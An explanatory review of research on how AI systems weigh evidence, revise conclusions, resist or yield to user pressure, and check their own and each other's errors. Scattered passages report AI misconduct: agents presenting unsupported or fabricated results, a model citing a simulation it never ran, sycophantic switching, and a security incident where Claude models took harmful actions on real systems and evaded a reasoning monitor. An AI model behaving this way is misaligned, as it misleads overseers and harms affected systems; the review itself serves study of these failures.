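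An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 on average under the usual right-or-wrong reward, whatever the stated confidence. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, it scores 0.36 on average if the stated confidence is 60%, and only 0.20 if it is 100%. In their experiments, training with this reward improved calibration substantially with no loss of accuracy, including on kinds of question that were not in the training data, while training with the usual reward often made calibration worse. These results are the most direct support for the claim that grading causes overconfidence, because changing the reward changed the calibration. The method needs questions with answers that a program can mark, such as exam questions. A disputed point of law may have no such answer until a court rules.

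For medical diagnosis, Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Arguments*, instead trained small models to imitate well-constructed arguments, in three stages modelled on a doctor's training. In the first, the model learns to extract the facts of a case and list possible diagnoses. In the second, it learns to justify the leading diagnosis and argue against the others. In the third, it learns to give a final diagnosis, rate its confidence as low, medium or high, note what is uncertain and list missing information. If the final diagnosis differs from the one it first favoured, the model must name the evidence that led to the change. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote several candidates for each part of each argument, and an automated scorer picked the best as training examples.

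The calibration test ran a 3-billion-parameter model five times on each of 50 cases and compared it with the same model trained on the complete arguments in a single stage.

| Stated confidence | Single-stage: share of replies | Single-stage: accuracy | Three-stage: share of replies | Three-stage: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 32.8% | 28.5% | 44.4% | 14.3% |
| Medium | 40.4% | 33.4% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
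| High | 26.8% | 35.2% | 17.2% | 82.2% |

The model trained in a single stage gave high-confidence diagnoses that were hardly better than its low-confidence ones. After three-stage training, the confidence labels separated good diagnoses from bad, and wrong diagnoses with high confidence fell from 17.4% of all replies to 3.1%.

The figure fell partly because the three-stage model used the label "high" less often. That alone would have brought it down to about 11% if the model's "high" diagnoses had remained as unreliable as before. The larger part of the fall, from about 11% to 3.1%, came from better separation of correct from incorrect diagnoses.

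The test was small. The three-stage model gave only 43 high-confidence replies, and because each case ran five times, they may come from as few as nine patients. Language models assigned the accuracy scores, which give partial credit for near misses. But doctors who rated a sample of the arguments without knowing their origin also preferred the three-stage model's statements of uncertainty. Overall accuracy was only 37%, far too low for clinical use. Stronger models make fewer and less obvious errors, and it is not yet known whether the same training would teach them to assign low confidence to those errors.

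## Do AI systems change their conclusions when the evidence requires it?

Suppose a diagnostic system gives a breathless patient an 80% chance of pneumonia and a 20% chance of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and has ruled out everything else. A test result then arrives that is 12 times likelier under embolism than under pneumonia. Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities. It is easiest to apply to odds, the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of the other:

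New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the result if the first explanation is right, divided by its chance if the second is right. The old odds of pneumonia against embolism are 80 / 20 = 4, and the likelihood ratio is 1/12. The new odds are 4 × 1/12 = 1/3, or one to three, so the probability of pneumonia should fall from 80% to 25%.

A system that still reports pneumonia at 80%, or lowers it only to 70%, has not revised its estimate enough for the evidence. The opposite failure, a form of sycophancy, is to abandon a conclusion merely because a user objects. An objection can be some evidence. If a doctor questions 60% of wrong diagnoses and 30% of right ones, her objection has a likelihood ratio of 1/2, which lowers the odds of pneumonia from 4:1 to 2:1 and its probability from 80% to 67%, so pneumonia should still be the leading diagnosis. If she asks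 "Are you sure?" after every answer, the ratio is 1 and the probability should not change.

Overconfidence can keep a system from changing its conclusion even if it applies the rule perfectly. If the system had started with pneumonia at 99%, the same test result would have lowered the odds from 99:1 to 8.25:1, leaving pneumonia at 89%. The error would be in the starting probability, but a tester who saw only the final diagnosis couldn't tell whether the system was overconfident at the start or failed to revise.

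### Both failures in one model

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found both failures in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It was then given a second model's answer and accuracy rate, which ranged from 50% (chance) to 100%. The researchers had invented this second model so that they could set both. In half of the conditions Gemma could see its own first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx".

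Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 39% and 85%, respectively. When its first answer was visible and it received no advice, Gemma never changed its answer, and its confidence rose by 21 points on average although it had received no new information.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma gave too much weight to disagreement. There were only two options, so by Bayes' rule a system should switch answers when an adviser disagrees and the adviser's accuracy is higher than the system's confidence in its first answer.

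| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switching is right below a confidence of | Gemma usually switched below a confidence of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually switched its answer after disagreement from an adviser that was only guessing (50% accuracy), even when its initial confidence was 70%. Some of these switches would have happened anyway, because Gemma's answers vary from one attempt to the next. On average, Gemma's confidence fell 2.6 times as far as it should have after disagreement and rose 1.1 times as far as it should have after agreement.

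When Gemma could see its first answer and the adviser disagreed, the two errors partly cancelled out, so its final confidence was only 9 points too high on average. A test that reported only this average would not have shown how badly the model weighed each part of the evidence. Kumaran and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and o1-preview tended to stick to answers they could see. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the questions were trivia, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current systems and in professional work.

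### Why a cure for one failure can worsen the other

To reduce sycophancy, developers can train a model on conversations in which the user objects to a right answer without giving a reason. In every such example, the best reply keeps the original answer. The model might learn to check whether an objection contains evidence, or it might learn never to change an answer, because the training rewards both equally.

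Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to resist pressure from users. They measured how often a model abandoned a right answer after the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?", and how often it corrected a wrong answer after receiving a note with the relevant evidence. Before the training, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 70.5% of its right answers and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones, averaged over four sets of questions. On one of these sets, on fact-checking, the training lowered the rate of abandoning right answers by 32.9 percentage points, but it also lowered the rate of correcting wrong ones by 53.7 points.

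Conversely, on a set of mathematical problems, training the same model to accept evidence raised its rate of justified corrections by 15.0 points, but also raised its rate of giving way by 11.7. Training on both kinds of example at once worked better, but not reliably. After this combined training, Llama-3.1-8B gave way much less and corrected itself more on a set of questions about obscure facts. Qwen3-8B, which had seldom given way before, did so more often on three of the four sets. Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same internal components drive both giving way and justified correction, which may be why it is hard to change one alone.

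Much stronger models show a similar pattern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 on multiple-choice questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer that differed from the model's own. The model's original answer was correct on half of the questions, and the suggested answer was correct on the other half.

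| Source of the suggestion | Claude Opus 5 adopted it | Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user | 21% | 78% |
| A source described as reliable, such as an expert or a textbook | 27% | 98% |

Opus 5 would rank far ahead on a test that measured only resistance to sycophancy, but it also seldom followed a reliable source, even though the source was right on half of the questions. It may have been too confident in its original answers for a single contrary statement to change them. That confidence would justify keeping the answers that were right, but it was itself an error where the answers were wrong. When Shapira and colleagues added instructions not to defer to the user, the models deferred less to users but also followed reliable sources less, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87).

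Telling some models that only an independent grader, and not the user, would see the answer made little difference to how often they adopted the user's false claim. If the models were only trying to please the user, they should have adopted the claim less often when the user would not see the answer. The result fits better with a general tendency to give too much weight to whatever a prompt asserts, although training on human preferences could still have produced that tendency.

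Resisting pressure need not conflict with responding to evidence. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) gave models separate training rewards for each. This reduced sycophancy on all their measures in five models. The method in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, by He, Xu and colleagues (2026), needs no training. The model identifies which words of a prompt are pressure and which are evidence, and a program then reduces the model's attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the evidence.

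How a model responds to objections also depends on how much room it has to reason. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a model's reply is cut short, giving way (abandoning a right answer) and self-correction (fixing a wrong one) behave like a single tendency to change the answer. With enough room, they separate, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. The paper recommends reporting the two rates together and calculating the point at which their effects on accuracy cancel out. If a system is right 90% of the time and a user objects to every answer, accuracy improves only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than nine times the share of right answers it abandons.

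### Recognising evidence without acting on it

In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested whether models revise their answers, using rules that hold by default but allow exceptions. In a simplified example, kitylus are normally blue and Atool is a kitylu, so Atool is presumably blue. If a later message adds that Atool belongs to a variety that is never blue, the correct answer to "Is Atool blue?" changes from yes to no. The invented words prevent a model from answering from memory. After every message, the model answers yes, no or unknown, and a program works out the correct answer. In one of the two kinds of task, the model also classifies the new fact as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or having no effect.

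When a new fact defeated a conclusion that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had accepted, the model correctly labelled the fact as weakening in 95.4% of turns but revised its answer correctly in only 20.3%. GPT-5.1 revised correctly in 3.5% of such turns, though it was right about 97% of the time when the new fact supported its answer. A lawyer or doctor who asked a model like GPT-5-mini whether a new document weakened its conclusion could get a correct "yes" and still receive the old conclusion.

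The result does not extend to every model or task. Qwen3-32B was 67 points more accurate on supporting facts than on defeating ones, but with extended reasoning the gap shrank to 1 point. GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model but still had a gap, so reasoning does not always remove it. Its gap nearly vanished on a second kind of task, where properties pass down a hierarchy of categories. When the right answer changed during a conversation, GPT-5-mini kept its initial answer throughout in 2% of cases, compared with 43% for GPT-5.1.

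A model may also understand less than its correct labels suggest. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the new fact's effect before asking for the conclusion, Gemma-4-31B's rate of correct "weakening" labels fell from 97% to 26%. Answering the main question first apparently helped it classify the fact.

### Research agents that ignore their own results

In DERELAB, each new fact comes with a question about it, whereas a research agent has to collect the facts itself and decide what they mean for its hypothesis. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Four domains, including simulating molecules and operating an atomic force microscope, had well-defined procedures. In three others, the agent had to form and test hypotheses to identify a molecule from its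 spectra, find which metal ions a solution contained, or work out a hidden electrical circuit from measurements. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, fell in between.

The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Each model worked inside two scaffolds, which are programs that pass a model's commands to its tools and return the results.

The researchers studied the agents' reasoning in a sample of traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent wrote and did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, evidence, judgement, update or commitment, then linked related steps, such as a piece of evidence and the hypothesis it contradicted. A program could search the resulting network for patterns. Suppose an agent proposes that a solution contains silver, adds chloride, sees none of the white solid that silver would form,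 and reports silver anyway. Its trace would contain a hypothesis, a test, evidence and a commitment, but no update.

| Pattern | Share of traces |
| --- | --- |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent gathered evidence and ignored it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| The agent brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

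The 68% and 26% figures are shares of traces, not of evidence or refuted hypotheses. An agent whose first hypothesis was right had nothing to revise, so agents may have revised more than 26% of refuted hypotheses. Some of the neglect was probably harmless, because agents ignored evidence most often in the domains with set procedures (82% of traces), where they also performed best. In the three domains that depended on testing hypotheses, they still ignored evidence in 60% of traces. On the hardest versions of the ion and spectra tasks, even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60%.

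The choice of scaffold, the software around the model, made little difference to success. It accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps improved results in a procedural domain, but in the harder domains agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. Neither scaffold required the agent to record its beliefs and revise them, so such a protocol might still help.

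Claude Sonnet 4.5 both labelled the traces and was one of the three models studied, which is a weakness. On 25 traces, its labels agreed with those of human experts 95.7% of the time, slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. But the labels cover only what the agent wrote, and an agent can take a result into account without mentioning it. The models are also old, with GPT-4o dating from 2024 and the other two from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for a newer model such as Claude Fable 5.2. The strongest of the three stated more hypotheses and gathered more evidence than the others, but its reasoning had a similar structure, which is some reason to doubt that general progress alone will solve the problem.

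### Tests that cannot prove a conclusion wrong

A system can weigh every result correctly and still keep a wrong conclusion if it never runs a test that could refute it. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this in people in 1960. He told them that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and let them propose other triples to find it. Someone who guessed "even numbers rising by two" might try 8-10-12 and hear "yes". But the actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so the answer would be "yes" under either rule. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the test can't separate the two. Trying 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits the actual rule but not the guess.

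Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of this task in *Failing to Falsify*, with various hidden rules and up to 45 rounds. They tested 11 configurations, counting a model with and without its thinking mode as two. Success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every configuration proposed more triples that fitted its current guess than triples that violated it, and those that proposed violating triples more often tended to find the rule more often.

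Thinking mode raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41%, even though the share of its tests that could disprove its guess fell from one in three to about one in eight. Prompts that psychologists had designed for people did improve the choice of tests. In one, the model had to construct a triple that reversed some property of the previous one, and in another it had to look for two complementary rules at once. Across the six configurations with thinking, the prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%. Most of the models without thinking did worse or no better with the two-rule prompt, so whether the prompts help depends on the model.

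Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that testing triples that fit the guess isn't always a mistake. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, such a triple can get a "no" and refute the guess. Most of their hidden rules were broad, like Wason's, which made these tests less useful than they might be elsewhere.

### Updates that the starting belief predicts

For a forecast or a disputed question of value, nobody can say in advance how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. But Bayes' rule has a consequence that a tester can check without knowing the right answer. Suppose the test in the opening example is positive in 60% of patients with embolism and 5% of those with pneumonia. With pneumonia at 80%, there is a 16% chance of a positive result, which would lower pneumonia to 25%, and an 84% chance of a negative one, which would raise it to about 90.5%. The average of the two outcomes,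 weighted by their chances, is

0.16 × 25% + 0.84 × 90.5% = 80%

which is the starting figure. A rational system can expect to change its confidence, but it can't expect to change it in a particular direction. If it could foresee ending up above 80%, it should be above 80% already. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) turned it into a test in *Martingale Score*. Another model reads a system's reasoning and rates the belief it expresses at the start and at the end, from 0 to 1. Over many questions, the researchers then fit a straight line:

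Change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

The slope M, called the Martingale Score, should be zero. A positive score means that beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, so the reasoning entrenches the initial view.

With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and prompt had positive scores. The six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are now old. The average score was 0.037 on forecasts and 0.103 on questions from a forum where people ask others to challenge their views. At a score of 0.103, two beliefs that start 60 points apart would move about 6 points further apart in one step of reasoning, and the effect can build up over several steps. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking hardly changed the average score (0.072 with the prompt, 0.075 without).

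A positive score could reflect entrenchment, or it could arise because a model's initial beliefs are too cautious and its reasoning rightly raises those above 50% and lowers those below it. On forecasts, scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores, which fits entrenchment better. The test covers only a model's internal reasoning, so it can't show how the model would respond to a new document or laboratory result.

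### Exact updating and open tasks

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) report much better results in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They created imaginary worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The model receives a starting probability for each class and exact formulas for how likely each result is under each class. After every experiment it outputs new probabilities, which the researchers compare with the exact Bayesian answer.

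When five open models had to answer without reasoning, the probability they gave to the true class was, by the end, on average more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal reasoner. Three of the models also had a native reasoning mode, and with it they came close to the exact answer however many experiments they had run. They set up the problem correctly and erred only in arithmetic.

A harder version required a computer simulation. Without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but reported the output of one it had never run. When it could execute code, it wrote and ran the simulation and matched the ideal reasoner. A reasoning model with the right tools therefore no longer has serious difficulty with the mathematics of Bayes' rule.

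Filbry and colleagues supplied the inputs for the calculation. In an open task, the system first has to recognize that a result bears on its conclusion, and a legal research tool may not connect a new judgment with the older precedent it overrules. The system also has to consider the right alternative and estimate how much likelier the result is under that alternative. Correct arithmetic can't fix a mistake in any of these steps. If the system in the opening example treats the test result as equally likely under both diagnoses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of pneumonia stays at 80%. If the system doesn't include embolism among the possible diagnoses, no test result can raise the probability it assigns to embolism.

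The models did worse when they had to supply more of the information themselves. In Filbry and colleagues' second test, a game of Twenty Questions about animals, the model listed the candidates, chose the questions and estimated how likely each answer was for each animal. Reasoning again helped a great deal, but performance still fell short of the ideal, and Gemma-4-31B's updates were mostly consistent for only about ten questions. The standard was also easier to meet, because the researchers calculated the ideal answer from the model's own estimates. A model with wrong estimates could still score well if it combined them consistently.

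Gemini 2.5 Pro matched an ideal reasoner on the hard protein problems but failed to find 27% of the hidden rules in *Failing to Falsify*, where it had to invent the hypotheses and choose the tests. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference, but it fits the view that generating and testing alternatives is harder for these models than calculating with them.

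Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities that had to be consistent with each other. For example, a film can't be more likely to get a rating of at least 95% than one of at least 90%. When the questions came in separate conversations, the answers broke such rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in only 10% of scenarios. An agent that works on a long project over several sessions without a shared record of its probabilities may therefore update consistently within each session but contradict itself between them.

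### Discounted evidence in a real incident

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines cases in which Claude models acted on real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Signs of the error accumulated as they worked.

In the most serious case, the model could recognise those signs. When investigators showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of Claude Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as real in about 1% of the steps in its written reasoning, and usually interpreted it as part of the simulation. Investigators also replayed the run, stopped it at one point and asked the model how likely a target was to be real.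 It put the chance at 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2% without any new evidence.

A failure of belief revision may explain only part of this. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to write that they might be, but barely changed what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet made it change course. Anthropic at first accepted the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation as the explanation, but later withdrew that judgement. It now describes both biased reasoning and recklessness, and has found no single root cause. A second, internal model also misread the evidence for a long time, but eventually recognised the truth and stopped. It may have stopped by luck, because it carried on in most of the replays.

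In a simulated version of the most serious case, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also tested a new automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the original incident, because the reasoning led the monitor, too, to treat the surroundings as simulated.

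## Can an AI system find its own mistakes?

Suppose an AI system drafts a memo on whether a client can still sue over a defective boiler, and makes four errors. It miscounts the months since the purchase. It misreads one of the client's emails and gets the purchase date wrong. It says the client has six years to sue, when a recent statute cut the period to four. It also cites a case that does not exist. The law firm could check the memo in four ways.

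The easiest check is to ask the system to reread its work in the same conversation. This may catch a miscount, because the system may not make the same random slip when it counts again. It is less likely to catch a misread email, because the conversation still contains the first reading. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B never changed an answer it could see unless it received advice.

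A copy of the model in a new conversation has no record of how the draft was written. It may read the date correctly if it receives the emails along with the memo, but with only the memo it has nothing to compare the date with. Either way, it has the same training as the first copy, so if the training text mostly gives six years, it will probably accept six years too.

A different model may have learned about the new statute. But developers train their models on much of the same public text, so an error common in that text can turn up in both models.

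The fourth check is a test against something outside any model, such as a search for the statute and the case in a legal database. The result does not depend on what any model has learned, so it exposes both the outdated period and the invented case. But it covers only what someone chose to test. A search can show that a case exists but not that it supports the argument, and it won't reveal the misread email.

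### Rereading

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) summarises two discouraging early results on self-correction, both from 2024. Huang and colleagues found that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes made their answers worse. Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the field and found no cases where prompting alone led to successful self-correction, except on tasks unusually well suited to it.

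Self-correction requires a model to detect that something is wrong, locate the error and produce a better answer. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured these abilities separately and found that weaker models, including GPT-3.5, corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model, though the models tested are old. The paper's hypothesis is that strong models make fewer shallow mistakes, so the errors that remain are deeper and harder to fix.

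Reasoning models already check their work as they go. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of replies from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek-R1 models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This may be why a further round of self-checking adds so little for reasoning models. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also found that self-correction methods raised accuracy in general but gave reasoning models only small gains while taking a lot of extra time.

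*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this built-in checking by planting errors in models' reasoning. Qwen3-4B openly backtracked and recovered from 42.7% of the errors in a set of grade-school problems and 81.9% in a competition set. On the grade-school set, models from the R1 family explicitly corrected fewer than 6% of the errors, but in 55–78% of cases they gave the right final answer while the error stayed in the reasoning. A reviewer who judges an answer by its reasoning could therefore reject a correct one.

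Song tested whether a fresh copy of a model is better at finding the model's mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), and Song then planted five errors in each. The same model reviewed them under four conditions.

| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same conversation, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% |
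| Same conversation, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Fresh copy, with the original instructions | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Fresh copy, with only the finished work | 27.1% | 31.5% |

The fresh copy that saw only the finished work clearly did better than a second review in the same conversation, but not clearly better than a single review. Song first reported an advantage over all three alternatives, then withdrew part of the claim after excluding a run with unverifiable records. Every kind of review missed more than 70% of the errors. The errors were planted and did not come from the model's own false beliefs. A fresh copy would share those beliefs, so it might do worse on real mistakes.

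Weaker models can benefit more from a change of setting. Song cites work by Tsui on 14 open models without reasoning training. These models often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the same error when it came from outside, with an average failure rate of 64.5%.

A system could also use its confidence to decide which answers to recheck. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, ran a pilot with GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025. The model read 45 invented cases, each with three versions of the prompt, and chose between Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive impairment from depression. When cases combined moderate evidence for Alzheimer's with conflicting signs of depression, accuracy fell to 44.4% while average confidence stayed at 72.8%. Confidence averaged 70% on the wrong answers and 76% on the right ones,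 so it was of little use for spotting the errors. Across the whole test, missing information lowered the model's confidence by about 5 points, but conflicting information had no measurable effect.

The 44.4% comes from 4 right answers in 9 trials, which covered only three cases. The model was underconfident in every other condition that had a right answer. Overall, it was 93.5% accurate with 78.4% confidence. The pilot therefore shows that a good average can hide a group of overconfident errors, but it doesn't show how common such groups are. GPT-5.5 answered every scorable trial correctly, so a test of current models needs harder cases.

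### Checkers that share errors

Two checkers are most useful when they make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If the first accepts a share p₁ of false claims, the second accepts a share p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

Share accepted by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

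Suppose Checker A accepts 100 of 1,000 false claims and Checker B accepts 50.

| Correlation | False claims both accept | A's errors that B catches | B's errors that A catches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 95 of 100 | 45 of 50 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 75 of 100 | 25 of 50 |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 50 | 50 of 100 | 0 of 50 |

At a correlation of 0.3, five times as many false claims get past both checkers as would if their errors were independent. At the maximum correlation, A accepts every false claim that B accepts, so adding A catches none of the errors B missed.

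Correlations of this size are realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items that divided them, so some of the 51 errors may be disputable.

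Models also make the same mistakes on questions with clearer answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17. That is 5.2% of the problems, about twice what the correlations between pairs of models predict. No method that votes or picks among the models' answers can get those 17 right.

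Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate overall.

In tests of open models with up to 72 billion parameters, Lu and colleagues found that checking answers with a model from another developer's family produced the largest gain in accuracy, and self-checking the smallest. They measured the gain by comparing the accuracy of the answers a checker approved with the accuracy of all the answers. For example, if a model is right on 70% of questions and 85% of the approved answers are right, the gain is 15 points. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to approve a wrong answer if they or a model from the same family had written it.

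Gorbett and colleagues found a smaller benefit. They trained simple classifiers to read models' judgements of fixed claims from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The benefit is limited because the p₁p₂ term in the formula remains even when the correlation falls, and a checker from another family may be less accurate. The two studies used different tasks, and Lu and colleagues' checkers reviewed answers that other models had written. Together, the results suggest that a checker that is both accurate and from another family is better than one that is merely different.

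Some errors that two models share are detectable without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give both models two opposite claims in separate prompts, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

### Errors that agents find but don't fix

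An agent can detect a mistake and still leave it in its report. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and software on 100 research tasks. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each agent had to plan a study, run it, write it up and review its own report. The resulting 800 runs, called AutoResearchEval, contain 45 kinds of failure. In 82.5% of the runs, the agent identified a critical flaw during its self-review but reported its original conclusion anyway. This was the most common failure, which Fei and colleagues call uncorrected self-awareness.

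One agent, for example, compared a simple model with a neural network for forecasting the energy demand of heating and cooling systems, and found that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained under 8% of the variation, and the agent itself noted that over 60% was typical. In its self-review, the agent wrote that the comparison was almost certainly broken and the headline finding "uninterpretable". It did not retrain the network, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure.

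An AI judge identified the failures from the runs' code, logs and reports. It agreed well with human experts on 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues are less confident in the labels for this group of failures than in those for more concrete ones. They suggest that the surrounding software could block a report until the agent changes the result or the claim, although they did not test this. Such a rule could only enforce corrections of flaws that the agent had written down, so it would not help when the agent never considered a rival hypothesis.

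Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found that agents received good criticism but used it badly. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' original authors graded the results 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

The agents' own reviews came from a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished PDF. These reviews were milder than the human experts', but most gave a "Weak Reject" and none recommended acceptance. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside AI tool, recommended accepting early drafts. Two other outside tools were far more critical, but both agents gave too much weight to the favourable review and cited it in their final reports.

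The self-reviews also identified many of the faults the experts later raised. In one case both the expert and the agent's reviewer described the personality traits in the experiment as "hand-picked". The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved similarly when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects. Since both of the agents' papers deserved rejection, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise bad research or reject nearly everything.

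The same agents did better when they could compare a claim with a record. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent, a helper that does part of the main agent's work, invented or misreported results. The main agent had instructions to double-check its helpers and caught all five.

### Checks outside the model

Software can require such comparisons. In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) gave eight machine-learning tasks to an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. When the agent was only prompted to reflect on and criticise its work, it claimed success on all eight tasks, but an outside check could verify none of them. EviBound adds two gates. Before a task runs, the agent must specify the record, measurements and files that would prove success. Afterwards, a program looks up the record, confirms that the run finished and checks that the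 files exist. With both gates, seven tasks passed, and the first gate blocked the eighth because its specification contained placeholders.

The improvement from zero to seven overstates the change in the agent's honesty. The version without gates did not have to keep records, so a task could fail verification even if the agent had done some of the work. The second gate alone stopped the false claims, although the version with only that gate failed two tasks. The first gate mainly caught faulty specifications before the agent wasted time on them. Because the test covered only eight tasks, each run once, it shows that the mechanism can work but provides little evidence of how often it would work elsewhere.

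These gates check that work was done without testing whether it supports the conclusion. The energy-demand study could have passed both, since the agent had run the comparison and calculated the 22.4% correctly. Physical experiments test more, but someone still has to interpret the measurements. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, was reported to have made dozens of new inorganic compounds. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Autonomous Research Agents* that the way it identified them was later questioned.

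### Machine-checked proof

Ding and colleagues rank ways to verify research, with formal proof at the top and a model's opinion in the lowest group. Every definition and step in a formal proof is written in a precise language that a program called a proof assistant can read. The program checks that each step follows by a fixed rule from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The author's confidence doesn't affect the result, and neither does the number of other models that would have accepted the same mistake.

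The method works for long arguments as well as short ones. In 2012, after six years of work, a team led by Georges Gonthier finished a computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem, a major result in the mathematics of symmetry. AI systems now write formal proofs too, and Ding and colleagues describe some that are trained using a proof assistant, rather than another model, to check which attempts succeed. A proof assistant checks every step, including those an expert reader might skip because they look obvious.

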